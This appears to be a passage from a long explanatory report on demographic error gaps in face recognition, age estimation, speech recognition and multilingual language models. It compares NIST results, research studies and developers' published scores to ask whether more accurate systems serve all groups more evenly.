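Grother's talk shows how large the differences can be within a single product. It examines an algorithm that Innovatrics, a biometrics company, submitted in March 2023, with the same threshold for everyone. When the algorithm compared men aged 20 to 35 with other men of the same age and country of birth, it produced these false match rates:

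| Country of birth | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The rate for Ghanaian-born men was about 15 times the rate for Polish-born men. The range is much wider when the groups also differ by sex and age. A second chart in the talk gives rates of 1 in 16,000 for young Polish-born men, 1 in 200 for Kenyan-born women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian-born women over 65. The highest rate is more than 220 times the lowest.

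The nominal false match rate at this threshold was 1 in 33,000, lower than the rate for any group just mentioned, so the owner of such a system might not expect any of these figures. The group rates are higher probably because people of the same sex, age and origin look more alike than people chosen at random. Grother and colleagues cite an earlier US government study in which pairing strangers by age, sex and race raised the false match rate about a hundredfold. In Grother's chart, many of the comparisons between men from different regions have a false match rate of one in a million, the lowest value the chart can display.

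An impostor's chance of passing as someone of the same sex, age and background is much higher than the nominal false match rate, and it is highest in groups whose members the algorithm is worst at telling apart. In a search, an innocent person from one of those groups is most at risk of being falsely matched when the database contains many people like them.

### How to summarise 50 error rates

By 2022 NIST had results for hundreds of combinations of algorithm and group, and it published a report, IR 8429, on how to summarise them. One of the report's measures is the highest group error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. (The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.) Another is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. An international standard has required both measures since 2024.

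The size of the gap depends heavily on how it is measured. Suppose three groups have false match rates of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The worst rate is 100 times the best and 10 times the geometric mean, but only 2.7 times the ordinary average, because the worst group contributes most of that average.

The ratio of the worst group's false match rate to the best group's is also unstable when the best group has very few false matches. If the best group's true rate is one in a million, a test with a million comparisons will find about one false match, and finding two instead would halve the ratio. The geometric mean uses every group's rate, so it depends less on a single chance result. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which found that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias.

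Companies can also choose the comparison that suits them. Corsight AI announced in 2022 that its algorithm had equal false match rates for men and women across Black and white test groups. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes Corsight's results in NIST's testing. The highest false non-match rate of any group was only 1.01 times the geometric mean across groups, but the highest false match rate was 20.63 times the mean. The announcement and the 20-fold figure can both be correct, because NIST's measure includes more groups.

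### Are more accurate algorithms more even?

Gaps in false non-match rates are mostly closing, at least in percentage points. Grother and colleagues found false non-match rates from below 0.5% to above 10% in 2019, and the lowest rates leave little room for a large absolute gap between groups. In high-quality application photographs, these errors were so rare that the researchers had difficulty measuring any difference between groups.

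An algorithm can become more accurate, as NIST and developers define accuracy, without its false matches becoming more evenly distributed across groups. For its table of false match results, last updated in March 2025, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000. It then summarizes accuracy by the false non-match rate, which is the share of true matches the algorithm misses. A better algorithm is therefore one that misses fewer true matches at the same overall false match rate.

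Grother and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that developers who entered NIST's tests had a prime incentive to reduce false non-matches. They planned to start publishing results that would push developers towards equal false match rates. The current table includes one such result, a worst-to-best ratio across 50 groups, but a developer can still move up the accuracy ranking without improving that ratio.

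An algorithm's accuracy does not determine whether its error rates are similar across groups. NEC's search algorithm was highly accurate and performed evenly across them. Grother asks whether the most accurate algorithm is unbiased, and presents a one-to-one algorithm that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020. It had low false match rates for Chinese faces, but its rates for other groups rose as high as about 1 in 150, compared with a nominal rate of 1 in 33,000.

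A more accurate algorithm can still reduce false matches indirectly, because its owner can raise the threshold without missing too many true matches. Grother recommends this as one way to control false positives. Raising the threshold reduces false matches for every group but may not make their rates more equal.

Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve in each of two groups. The curves have the same spread, but group B's average is 0.8 standard deviations higher than group A's. The table gives thresholds in standard deviations above group A's average.

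| Threshold | False match rate in A | False match rate in B | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 22 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 75,000 | 47 |

The first row is close to the real figures for Polish-born and Ghanaian-born men, and it shows that a modest difference in average scores can produce a very large difference in false matches. The stricter threshold cuts group B's risk by 98%, but it cuts group A's by more than 99%, so the ratio of B's risk to A's doubles. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but the arithmetic is the same as for a model that always lags by a constant amount on a new population.

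To reduce the ratio, a developer has to bring the two curves closer together. Grother and colleagues suggest more diverse training data, refined training methods, and a search for facial features that can distinguish even twins. They also suggest combining face recognition with iris recognition, but advise against giving people individual thresholds.

### Has the gap narrowed since 2019?

Grother shows that the false non-match rate of algorithms from one US developer, Rank One Computing, fell between 2017 and 2026, and calls the gains broad and durable. Even algorithms well below the top are now fairly accurate. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the algorithm ranked 112th out of more than 350 on border photographs had a false non-match rate of 1.08% at a false match rate of one in a million.

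Some of the measured improvement comes from more accurate test labels rather than better algorithms. In 2019, NIST replaced its set of mugshots with one whose identity labels were more reliable (NIST, 2019). Some of the old labels had assigned photographs of different people to the same person, so an algorithm was marked wrong for correctly not matching them. False non-match rates were substantially lower on the new set, so comparing rates from before and after the change would overstate how much the algorithms improved.

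Evidence of progress on false matches is much weaker. In 2019, false match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Grother's 2023 example has a factor of more than 220, and the December 2025 guide highlights a factor of about 200 for searches. These figures don't establish that the gap has widened, because both describe algorithms chosen as illustrations. The 2023 figure also combines country, sex and age, which gives more extreme results than looking at each separately, and the search figure depends on the database. But they do show that the problem has not disappeared as the technology matured.

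Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that the leading algorithms changed in NIST's latest one-to-one results, from September 2026, but differences between groups remained. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, also described performance improving each year while the error rates of many systems still differed by group.

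The gap in false non-matches between groups has narrowed in percentage points, but the ratio of false match rates has persisted in many products. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences in accuracy between products are narrowing in NIST's search tests. When several products are almost equally accurate, a buyer loses little accuracy by choosing one with more even false match rates, so market pressure may help if buyers start to compare those rates.

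Owners also have to replace old software to benefit from improvements. Grother lists the continued use of outdated algorithms as a risk. Until owners upgrade, the people a system serves worst may face the error rates of several years ago, even when better products are available.

### The errors that remain

Grother considers face recognition solved, with qualifications. A search with a recent leading algorithm should succeed if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is adequate. Grother tested this by adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people. Algorithms from about 2023 could find it using a photograph with his head turned 60 degrees, and by 2026 algorithms could find it using one with his head turned 90 degrees.

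The remaining false non-matches mostly involve very poor images, injuries, long intervals between photographs, and children, whose faces change quickly. In one test, an algorithm from Clearview AI searched a database of 1.6 million people for travellers whose stored photograph dated from their early teens. When the two photographs were ten years apart, it missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Recognition worked best for people who were between 30 and 60 in their first photograph.

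Other algorithms did much better on the same task, so part of the gap comes from the software. But a face at 13 contains only limited information about the same face at 23, so some errors are probably unavoidable. Taking a new photograph every few years would supply the missing information, and would probably help more reliably than training on more children's faces.

Men were easier to recognise than women in this test except in the teenage years, so the pattern from 2002 has partly persisted through more than two decades of improvement. The technology has also become less sensitive to some kinds of poor photography. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that in tests by NIST and other agencies, a poor image quality score did not always predict a failed match. If algorithms now work despite bad lighting and awkward angles, differences between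 groups caused by the camera should also shrink.

Children also have a higher risk of false matches. Apple says the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID is less than one in a million. It warns that the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike, and children under 13, whose distinct facial features may not have fully developed. The average error rate among adults is therefore a poor guide to how well a system would work in a school.

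### Estimating a person's age

NIST also tests software that estimates age from a face, which shops and websites use to keep minors from buying restricted products or seeing adult content. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results, and NIST has updated them frequently as developers submit new algorithms. In age estimation, the gaps between groups do seem to be shrinking. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average error and the differences between groups were falling among the newest algorithms in May 2026. Innovatrics, for example, reduced its average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years.

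The way NIST scores the two tasks may partly explain why their results differ. In face recognition, NIST holds the overall false match rate constant, so better algorithms do not automatically have fewer false matches. In age estimation, the main measure is the average error in years. This average is not fixed, so it can fall for every group as algorithms improve, and the absolute gaps between groups will tend to shrink with it, even if the ratios do not.

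The best algorithms also still show some clear differences between groups. An algorithm from the company Entrust had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women, the lowest so far in NIST's test, and 12.8% for men, the second-lowest so far.

A shop that has to keep minors from buying alcohol may care more about false positives. In a "Challenge 25" check, the system asks for identification unless it estimates that the customer is over 25. A false positive is a 14- to 17-year-old who passes. The best algorithm in May 2026 had a false positive rate of 1.7%, plus or minus 1 percentage point. That margin makes small differences between the leading algorithms hard to confirm.

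The rankings of age estimation algorithms also change with the demographic group, the image resolution and the age limit, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*. A website that needs to identify children under 16 could therefore choose the wrong algorithm if it relied on a ranking for customers around 25.

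## Has better speech recognition become better for every speaker?

Speech recognition systems turn speech into text for captions, dictation, voice assistants and medical notes. The evidence on gaps between groups is patchier than NIST's record of face recognition because researchers have mostly run separate studies on different recordings. In the few studies that ran several versions of a system on the same recordings, errors usually fell for every group, but the gaps closed in some model families and widened in others.

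The usual measure is *word error rate*:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone says "please call my sister before lunch and tell her everything" and the system writes "please do call my mister before lunch and tell everything", it has added "do", replaced "sister" with "mister" and dropped "her". Three errors in ten spoken words give a word error rate of 30%. The rate can exceed 100% because a system can add more words than the person said.

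### Five commercial systems in 2020

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white people in the United States. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, a gap of 16 points and a ratio of 1.8. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's was the least accurate, at 45% and 23%. Microsoft's gap was much smaller than Apple's (12 points compared with 22), but the ratios were almost the same (1.8 and 2.0).

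The averages understate the difference in usefulness. If an error rate above 50% makes a transcript unusable, then 23% of the clips of Black speakers had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the clips of white speakers.

Speech recognisers of that period generally combined an acoustic model, which interprets sounds, with a language model, which predicts likely words. Koenecke and colleagues could not inspect the companies' models, but three findings suggest that the gap came from the acoustic model. The systems' vocabularies covered 98–99% of the words that either group used. The Black speakers' words were also easier for three public language models to predict, partly because those speakers used fewer different words. Finally, the researchers compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had said in identical words. Error rates were about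 twice as high for the Black speakers, so the gap on these phrases must have come from how the systems handled pronunciation or rhythm.

The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so region could explain part of the gap. But error rates were higher in clips with more features of African American English. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few of these features, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento.

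### Newer models and Black speakers

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on Fair-Speech, a collection of about 26,000 recordings of US speakers reading the same sentences. The models include several sizes of Whisper, which OpenAI first released in 2022, and of two newer families, Granite and Qwen3-ASR. The newer models pass the audio to a language model already trained on text.

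| Model | White speakers' error | Black speakers' error | Absolute gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 points | 1.8 |
| Whisper medium | 9.8% | 12.4% | 2.6 points | 1.3 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Granite, 2 billion parameters | 10.0% | 13.4% | 3.4 points | 1.3 |
| Granite, 8 billion | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 points | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR, 0.6 billion | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.0 points | 3.7 |
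| Qwen3-ASR, 1.7 billion | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

As the models grew, the gap nearly closed in Whisper, narrowed in Qwen and widened in Granite. Whisper's near-equality is less impressive than it looks, because large-v3 made almost three times as many errors for white speakers as for Asian speakers, whose error rate was 3.3%. Replacing Whisper large-v3 with the larger Qwen model would cut errors by 70% for white speakers but only by about a sixth for Black speakers. Both groups would be better off, but the gap between them would widen on both measures.

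Ginjala and colleagues conclude that adding a language model does not widen racial gaps. They compare the worst-served of seven ethnic groups with the best-served, and by that measure Whisper large-v3 and the larger Qwen model are almost equal, at 3.1 and 3.0. Their conclusion therefore depends on the choice of groups. Fair-Speech also cannot be used to test whether a language model mishandles dialect grammar, because all the speakers read the same sentences.

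### Accents

The same researchers tested accents on Common Voice, for which volunteers record themselves reading sentences.

| Model | US accent | Indian accent | Absolute gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 11.5% | 17.6% | 6.1 points | 1.5 |
| Whisper medium | 8.8% | 13.2% | 4.4 points | 1.5 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.5% | 19.0% | 11.5 points | 2.5 |
| Granite, 2 billion | 8.3% | 10.4% | 2.1 points | 1.3 |
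| Granite, 8 billion | 10.6% | 12.9% | 2.3 points | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-ASR, 0.6 billion | 7.5% | 11.1% | 3.6 points | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR, 1.7 billion | 5.8% | 7.8% | 2.0 points | 1.3 |

Whisper large-v3 is the most accurate Whisper model overall, but it did worse on Indian accents than the smallest one because it added more words that the speakers had not said. These added words rose from 1.5% in the medium model to 9.6% in large-v3. Excluding them, the error rate on Indian accents fell from 14.4% to 11.7% to 9.4% as the models grew. Many of the added words came from loops in which the model repeated a phrase, and a few changed the meaning, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". Large-v3 also differs from the smaller models in its training data and in how it encodes audio, so its size may not be the cause.

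Granite's larger model had a higher error rate on African accents than its smaller one, 16.1% compared with 10.0%. The larger Qwen model had the most even results across accents, but only in clean recordings. With moderate background noise, its error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but stayed around 4% for Canadian accents.

Gaps persist in models that answer speech directly. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and a second commercial model on spoken questions. OpenAI's model answered 93.8% correctly when the voice had a General American accent and 88.1% when it had a Mandarin accent. The second model scored 94.6% and 89.8%. Both made about 1.9 times as many errors with the Mandarin accent. This is close to the ratio between error rates for Black and white speakers in 2020, though the task is different.

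A second-language accent can affect speech recognition more than age or region does. In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) tested nine company systems and three of their own models on Dutch and Flemish recordings. The largest gap between native and non-native speakers was 41.4 points, and the largest between age groups was 16.1. Regional gaps were mostly small, but older people from the southern Netherlands had clearly higher error rates than those from the north. They tested Microsoft's service in 2024 and again in 2025, and concluded that company updates do not always narrow the gaps.

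Speech recognition accuracy varies among non-native speakers. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) found lower error rates for Hindi speakers than for Chinese and Vietnamese speakers across five systems.

### Children and older adults

Larger models recognise children's speech better, but only up to a point. *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (2025) tested two model families, Whisper and OWLS, on eight collections of children's speech. Errors fell as models grew to about 1 billion parameters, then levelled off or rose in larger models, the largest of which was an OWLS model with 9 billion. The medium Whisper model's error rate was 39.1% at ages 4 to 7, 2.9 times its rate of 13.5% at ages 8 to 10. However, *ChildVox* (2026) found that the largest Whisper model did best on both of its collections, so the levelling-off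 may depend on the recordings.

New versions of Whisper have brought uneven gains. *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025) reports nearly the same error rate for children reading aloud with large-v2 (9.4%) and large-v3 (9.3%), and the newer model invented more text. *Arabic Little STT* (2025) reports that the error rate for Arabic-speaking children fell from 82% to 66% between the same two versions. That is still 50 points higher than the 16.0% reported on a standard adult test, or 4.1 times the adult rate. The adult figure seems to come from the original Whisper paper, which appeared before large-v3, so the ratio for large-v3 may be higher.

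Results for older adults are inconsistent. On Fair-Speech, Whisper small had error rates of 6.8% for people aged 18 to 22 and 12.8% for those aged 46 to 65. Whisper large-v3 reduced these to 5.0% and 11.4%, but the gap grew slightly, from 6.0 to 6.4 points, and the ratio rose from 1.9 to 2.3. The larger Qwen model had a lower error rate for the older group (2.8%) than for the younger one (3.5%). Zhang and colleagues found that every system made more errors for older Dutch speakers than for Dutch teenagers, but several made fewer errors for older Flemish speakers than for Flemish teenagers when both read aloud. Differences in dialect or recording quality may partly explain the age differences in these collections.

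### Speech disorders

The largest gaps are for people whose speech is hard to understand. Dysarthria is a group of disorders that weaken control of the muscles used to speak. The table gives error rates from *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) for people with mild dysarthria and for a group with much more severe dysarthria.

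| Model | Mild | More severe | Absolute gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 1.6% | 52.9% | 51 points | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 66.0% | 65 points | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 60.1% | 59 points | 69 |

GPT-4o made fewer errors than Whisper for speakers with mild dysarthria but more for speakers with severe dysarthria. It made fewer errors than GPT-4o mini for both groups, and the absolute gap between the groups' error rates was smaller, but the ratio of the severe group's error rate to the mild group's was higher. Error rates varied widely within the severe group, so the difference between Whisper and GPT-4o for those speakers is uncertain.

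In a starker reversal, Zhang and colleagues found that Google's Chirp 2 was the most accurate of the systems they tested on ordinary Dutch speech but the least accurate on recordings of a man with severe dysarthria. The study included only one such speaker, so it cannot establish a general pattern, but it shows that a system's average accuracy can reveal little about how well it recognizes a particular person's speech.

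Aphasia is a language disorder that usually follows a stroke or other brain injury. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared six commercial services using transcripts from October 2023. Rev AI did best, with error rates of 12% for people with aphasia and 6% for a control group, and Microsoft did worst, with 17% and 9%. As in 2020, the ratio was close to 2 for both the best and the worst service. Among people with aphasia, error rates ranged from 11.7% for the mildest type to 30.5% for the most severe.

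There is less evidence on how recognition of stuttered speech has changed over time. In *AS-70* (2024), a test on Mandarin, Whisper large-v2 had a character error rate of about 95% for people with severe stutters, often because it wrote far too many repetitions. Further training on stuttered speech cut this to about 19%, so most of that error was avoidable.

### Text that nobody spoke

Word error rate gives a harmless slip the same weight as an invented accusation. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in spring 2023 and found that about 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38% included violence, false claims about people or false signs of authority, such as made-up web links. In one recording, a speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a man and a cat, and Whisper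 added a blood-soaked stroller.

Transcripts contained invented text for 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of a control group. Pauses seem to be part of the reason. On average, 41% of a recording had no detectable speech when the speaker had aphasia, compared with 15% in the control group, and invented text was more likely when a larger share of the recording was silent.

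OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, and the researchers then re-ran the 187 recordings that had caused the problem. Only 12 still did: 9 of the 92 from people with aphasia and 3 of the 95 from the control group. The update fixed 90% of the aphasia recordings and 97% of the control recordings. These numbers are too small to establish that the ratio between the groups widened, but they fit the familiar pattern of a large improvement that leaves the remaining errors less evenly spread.

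Transcripts of the same 187 recordings from five competing companies' services contained no invented text. This is weaker evidence against invented text in those services than it seems, because the researchers had selected recordings on which Whisper failed, and another system might fail on different ones. Zhang and colleagues later found a lot of invented text in Google's Chirp 2 transcripts of the man with dysarthria.

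Newer systems have reduced the problem but not ended it. All five newer models that Ginjala and colleagues tested added far fewer words than Whisper large-v3 on Indian accents. But when the researchers blanked out 30% of the audio, about half of the words that Granite added were repetitions. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) finds that the problem persists and notes that developers have trained other models on Whisper's transcripts, which could pass the defect on.

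One remedy is to filter out silence before transcription, but this can delete quiet speech. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Word Error Rate* that such a filter raised Whisper's error rate on whispered English from 10.1% to 51.4%. They also tested current commercial services. Between normal speech in a quiet room and whispers, Zoom's error rate rose from 7.4% to 34.7%, while OpenAI's rose from 7.3% to 8.8%. Those figures come from one speaker, but in recordings of 107 people, four systems lost 7–31% of whispered words while six others lost under 2%. People with weak voices could plausibly face the same problem.

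### Why old and new results are hard to compare

The 2020 study used interviews, while most of the newer tests use people reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe. The fall in the error rate for Black speakers from 35% to 8.5% therefore reflects both better technology and an easier test. Real conversations can still be very difficult to transcribe. In *Decoding disparities*, which used recordings of nurses' home visits, the median error rate was 39% for Amazon's general service and 84% for Whisper, partly because systems attributed words to the wrong speaker.

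Error rates can differ widely even when the model and collection are the same. Zhang and colleagues measured error rates of 23.0–37.4% for Whisper large-v2 on a collection of Dutch and Flemish speech, while an earlier study had reported 13.3–20.5%. Much of the difference came from cutting the audio into single utterances, which gave the model less context. A change in set-up can shift error rates by more than many of the gaps between groups.

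Measured error rates also depend on the reference transcript. Koenecke and colleagues changed "aks" to "ask" in the 2020 transcripts, because no system writes "aks" and every instance would otherwise have counted as an error. Grammar is harder to standardise. If a speaker says "he a pastor" and the system writes "he's a pastor", that counts as an error only if the transcriber kept the speaker's wording instead of changing it to standard English.

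Mei and colleagues found that Whisper did better than Amazon on the speech of people with aphasia when the transcripts kept hesitations and repetitions, but worse when they left these out. All six people with aphasia they asked preferred the tidied version, which they felt best reflected what they had meant to say. Speech therapists may need the version with repetitions, because these help them track a patient's recovery.

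Finally, a model may have been trained on the test material. The sentences in Common Voice come from Wikipedia, which language models commonly train on, and NVIDIA trained the Dutch system in Zhang and colleagues' study on an earlier version of Common Voice. Ginjala and colleagues doubt that this explains the newer models' advantage, partly because the advantage remained when they blanked out pieces of the audio. But a model that had memorized a sentence could fill in the missing pieces. Memorization could also help most with accents the model transcribes poorly, making the accent gap look smaller than it would be in a real conversation.

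## Do language models serve all languages, dialects and users better as they improve?

Some developers publish their language models' test scores in several languages. Of these, models usually score lowest in Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers, mostly in Nigeria, but relatively little text online. On one test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more than 50 points less accurate in Yoruba than in English. On another, Anthropic's best model of late 2026 is at most 1.5 points less accurate in Yoruba. Gaps are still wide on harder tests and in languages that developers leave out of their published scores. A model can also understand a dialect well but judge its speakers harshly, which accuracy scores do not measure.

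### OpenAI's scores

MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, originally in English. For its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI translated the questions by machine and tested GPT-4 in 26 languages. In 24 of them, GPT-4 did better than any earlier language model had done in English. GPT-4's scores in some of those languages could still be almost 15 points below its English score, because the best earlier English score was about 71% and GPT-4's was 86%. OpenAI also warned that the translations sometimes lost subtle information, which may lower scores, and kept some names in English, which may raise them.

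OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has scores for several models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, in English and five African languages.

| Model | English | Yoruba | Absolute gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3% | 27.3% | 53 points | 3.7 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 31.7% | 58 points | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 65.8% | 29 points | 6.6 |

Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first two models did barely better than that in Yoruba. From the first model to the second, errors fell by almost half in English but by only 6% in Yoruba, so both the absolute gap and the ratio between the two error rates grew. GPT-4o then halved the errors in both languages, which halved the absolute gap but left the ratio unchanged.

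Results were initially worse in Amharic than in Yoruba. OpenAI reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.1% in Amharic, compared with 62.1% in Swahili. The Amharic score is far below chance, which suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer.

To test later models, OpenAI had MMLU professionally translated into 14 languages. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores on this version for five models from 2025. The translated test doesn't include English, so the table compares Yoruba with French.

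| Model | French | Hindi | Yoruba | Gap, French to Yoruba | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.2% | 78.8% | 50.1% | 30 points | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.6% | 82.2% | 62.4% | 22 points | 2.4 |
| o3-mini | 83.7% | 81.1% | 63.7% | 20 points | 2.2 |
| o4-mini | 87.4% | 85.9% | 70.8% | 17 points | 2.3 |
| o3 | 90.6% | 89.8% | 78.0% | 13 points | 2.3 |

The absolute gap in error rates between Yoruba and French was less than half as wide for the best model as for the weakest, but the ratio hardly changed. Every model gave wrong answers more than twice as often in Yoruba as in French. In Hindi, errors were only 7–16% more common than in French.

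These are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and gpt-oss-120b has three settings for how long it does so. Going from the lowest setting to the highest raised its Yoruba score from 49.7% to 62.4% and its French score from 79.6% to 84.6%. This narrowed the gap from 30 points to 22. But errors fell by about a quarter in both languages, so the error rate in Yoruba stayed between 2.4 and 2.5 times the rate in French.

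### Anthropic's scores

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page that the company updates as it releases models, gives each model's score in other languages as a percentage of its English score. The figures below for 2024 and 2025 models are based on the professionally translated MMLU and come from the page as it stood in October 2025 and from its next version. Haiku is the smallest kind of Claude model, and Opus was the largest until 2026.

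| Model | Hindi, relative to English | Yoruba, relative to English |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 (2024) | 80.1% | 46.1% |
| Sonnet 3.5 v2 (2024) | 89.3% | 64.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 92.4% | 52.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 96.7% | 79.7% |
| Opus 4.1 (2025) | 96.8% | 80.3% |
| Haiku 5.5 (2026) | 96.6% | 87.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | 98.5% | 93.6% |
| Opus 5.5 (2026) | 99.2% | 96.3% |
| Fable 5.2 (2026) | 99.4% | 98.5% |

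The gap with English narrowed earlier for Hindi than for Yoruba. Between Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, Hindi's shortfall relative to English fell by 62%, while Yoruba's fell by only 12%. Yoruba's shortfall then fell by 73% between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5.

The 2026 figures come from a different test, Global-MMLU, which extends MMLU to 42 languages, and this change may explain some of the jump. The models also had different amounts of time to reason. The two 2024 models answered without the extended thinking that later ones used, and the 2026 models ran at maximum effort.

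Relative scores do not give the error ratio, because that also depends on how accurate the model is in English. If *E* is the share of questions it gets right in English and *r* is its relative score in Yoruba, then

error ratio = (1 − *r* × *E*) ÷ (1 − *E*)

If Opus 4.1 got 90% right in English, it got about 72% right in Yoruba, so its error rate in Yoruba was 2.8 times its error rate in English. Fable 5.2's ratio could be that high only if its English accuracy exceeded 99%. At 95%, the ratio would be about 1.3. If the two tests are roughly comparable, the gap between English and Yoruba has therefore very probably narrowed on both measures, unlike in OpenAI's 2025 models.

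Differences this small are near the limit of what the test can measure. The scores in the current version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* exclude questions that a safety filter blocked or that the model left unanswered, up to 1.7% of the total for any score. That is slightly more than the 1.5% by which Fable 5.2's Yoruba score falls short. Any mistakes in MMLU's original answer key carry over into every translation, which gives all languages the same error floor and draws their scores together. The English questions have also been public for years, so a model may answer a translated question correctly because the English original was in its training data.

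Cheaper models still perform less evenly across languages. According to Anthropic, moving from Fable 5.2 to Haiku 5.5 lowers the relative score by 1.7 points in Spanish and 11.5 points in Yoruba. A business that tested a small model only in English and Spanish before choosing it to save money would miss the much larger drop in Yoruba.

### Does the gap reopen on harder tests?

*MGSM-Pro* (2026) takes school maths problems in several languages and makes them harder by changing the names and numbers and adding irrelevant details. The table compares the original questions with the version that has all three changes.

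| Model | Questions | English | Yoruba | Absolute gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Original | 95.6% | 52.0% | 44 points | 11 |
| | Changed | 78.8% | 30.2% | 49 points | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Original | 96.4% | 76.2% | 20 points | 6.6 |
| | Changed | 90.6% | 59.6% | 31 points | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Original | 98.4% | 66.1% | 32 points | 21 |
| | Changed | 89.5% | 51.9% | 38 points | 4.6 |

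The gap reopens by 5 to 11 percentage points, but the error ratio falls sharply for all three models. The ratio on the original questions is unstable because there are 250 of them and DeepSeek-V3 got only four wrong in English.

Gaps measured in probits, the bell-curve scale, depend less on how hard the test is. For gpt-oss-120b, Yoruba is 1.1 probits behind English on both versions, so the gap in points widened only because both scores fell. For the other two models, the gap shrank from about 1.7 probits to between 1.2 and 1.3. A model can therefore have a small gap in points on an easy test and a large one on a hard test without having become more uneven across languages.

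The table also shows that English scores can be a poor guide to performance in other languages. DeepSeek-V3 beat gpt-oss-120b in English on the original problems but was 10 points behind it in Yoruba.

On medical questions in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), o4-mini scored 67.1% in French and 49.2% in Yoruba. This 18-point gap is about the same as its 17-point gap on the translated MMLU, but its error rate in Yoruba was only 1.5 times its error rate in French, compared with 2.3 times on MMLU. The ratio was lower because the model made more errors on the medical questions in both languages, and its error rate rose proportionally more in French.

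These two tests date from January 2026, before the newest Claude models, so they can't show whether near-equality on Global-MMLU would hold on harder questions. It probably would if Yoruba is now only slightly behind in probits, but it might not if the scores are close because the test has become too easy.

### Languages missing from the tables

Anthropic publishes scores for 14 languages besides English, out of the roughly 7,000 that people speak. Yoruba has the lowest score of the 14, but models can score lower in languages not on the list. In the same medical test, o4-mini scored 73.3% in English, 61.4% in Swahili, 55.2% in Zulu and 32.3% in Wolof, a language of Senegal. Its Wolof score was 17 points below its Yoruba score.

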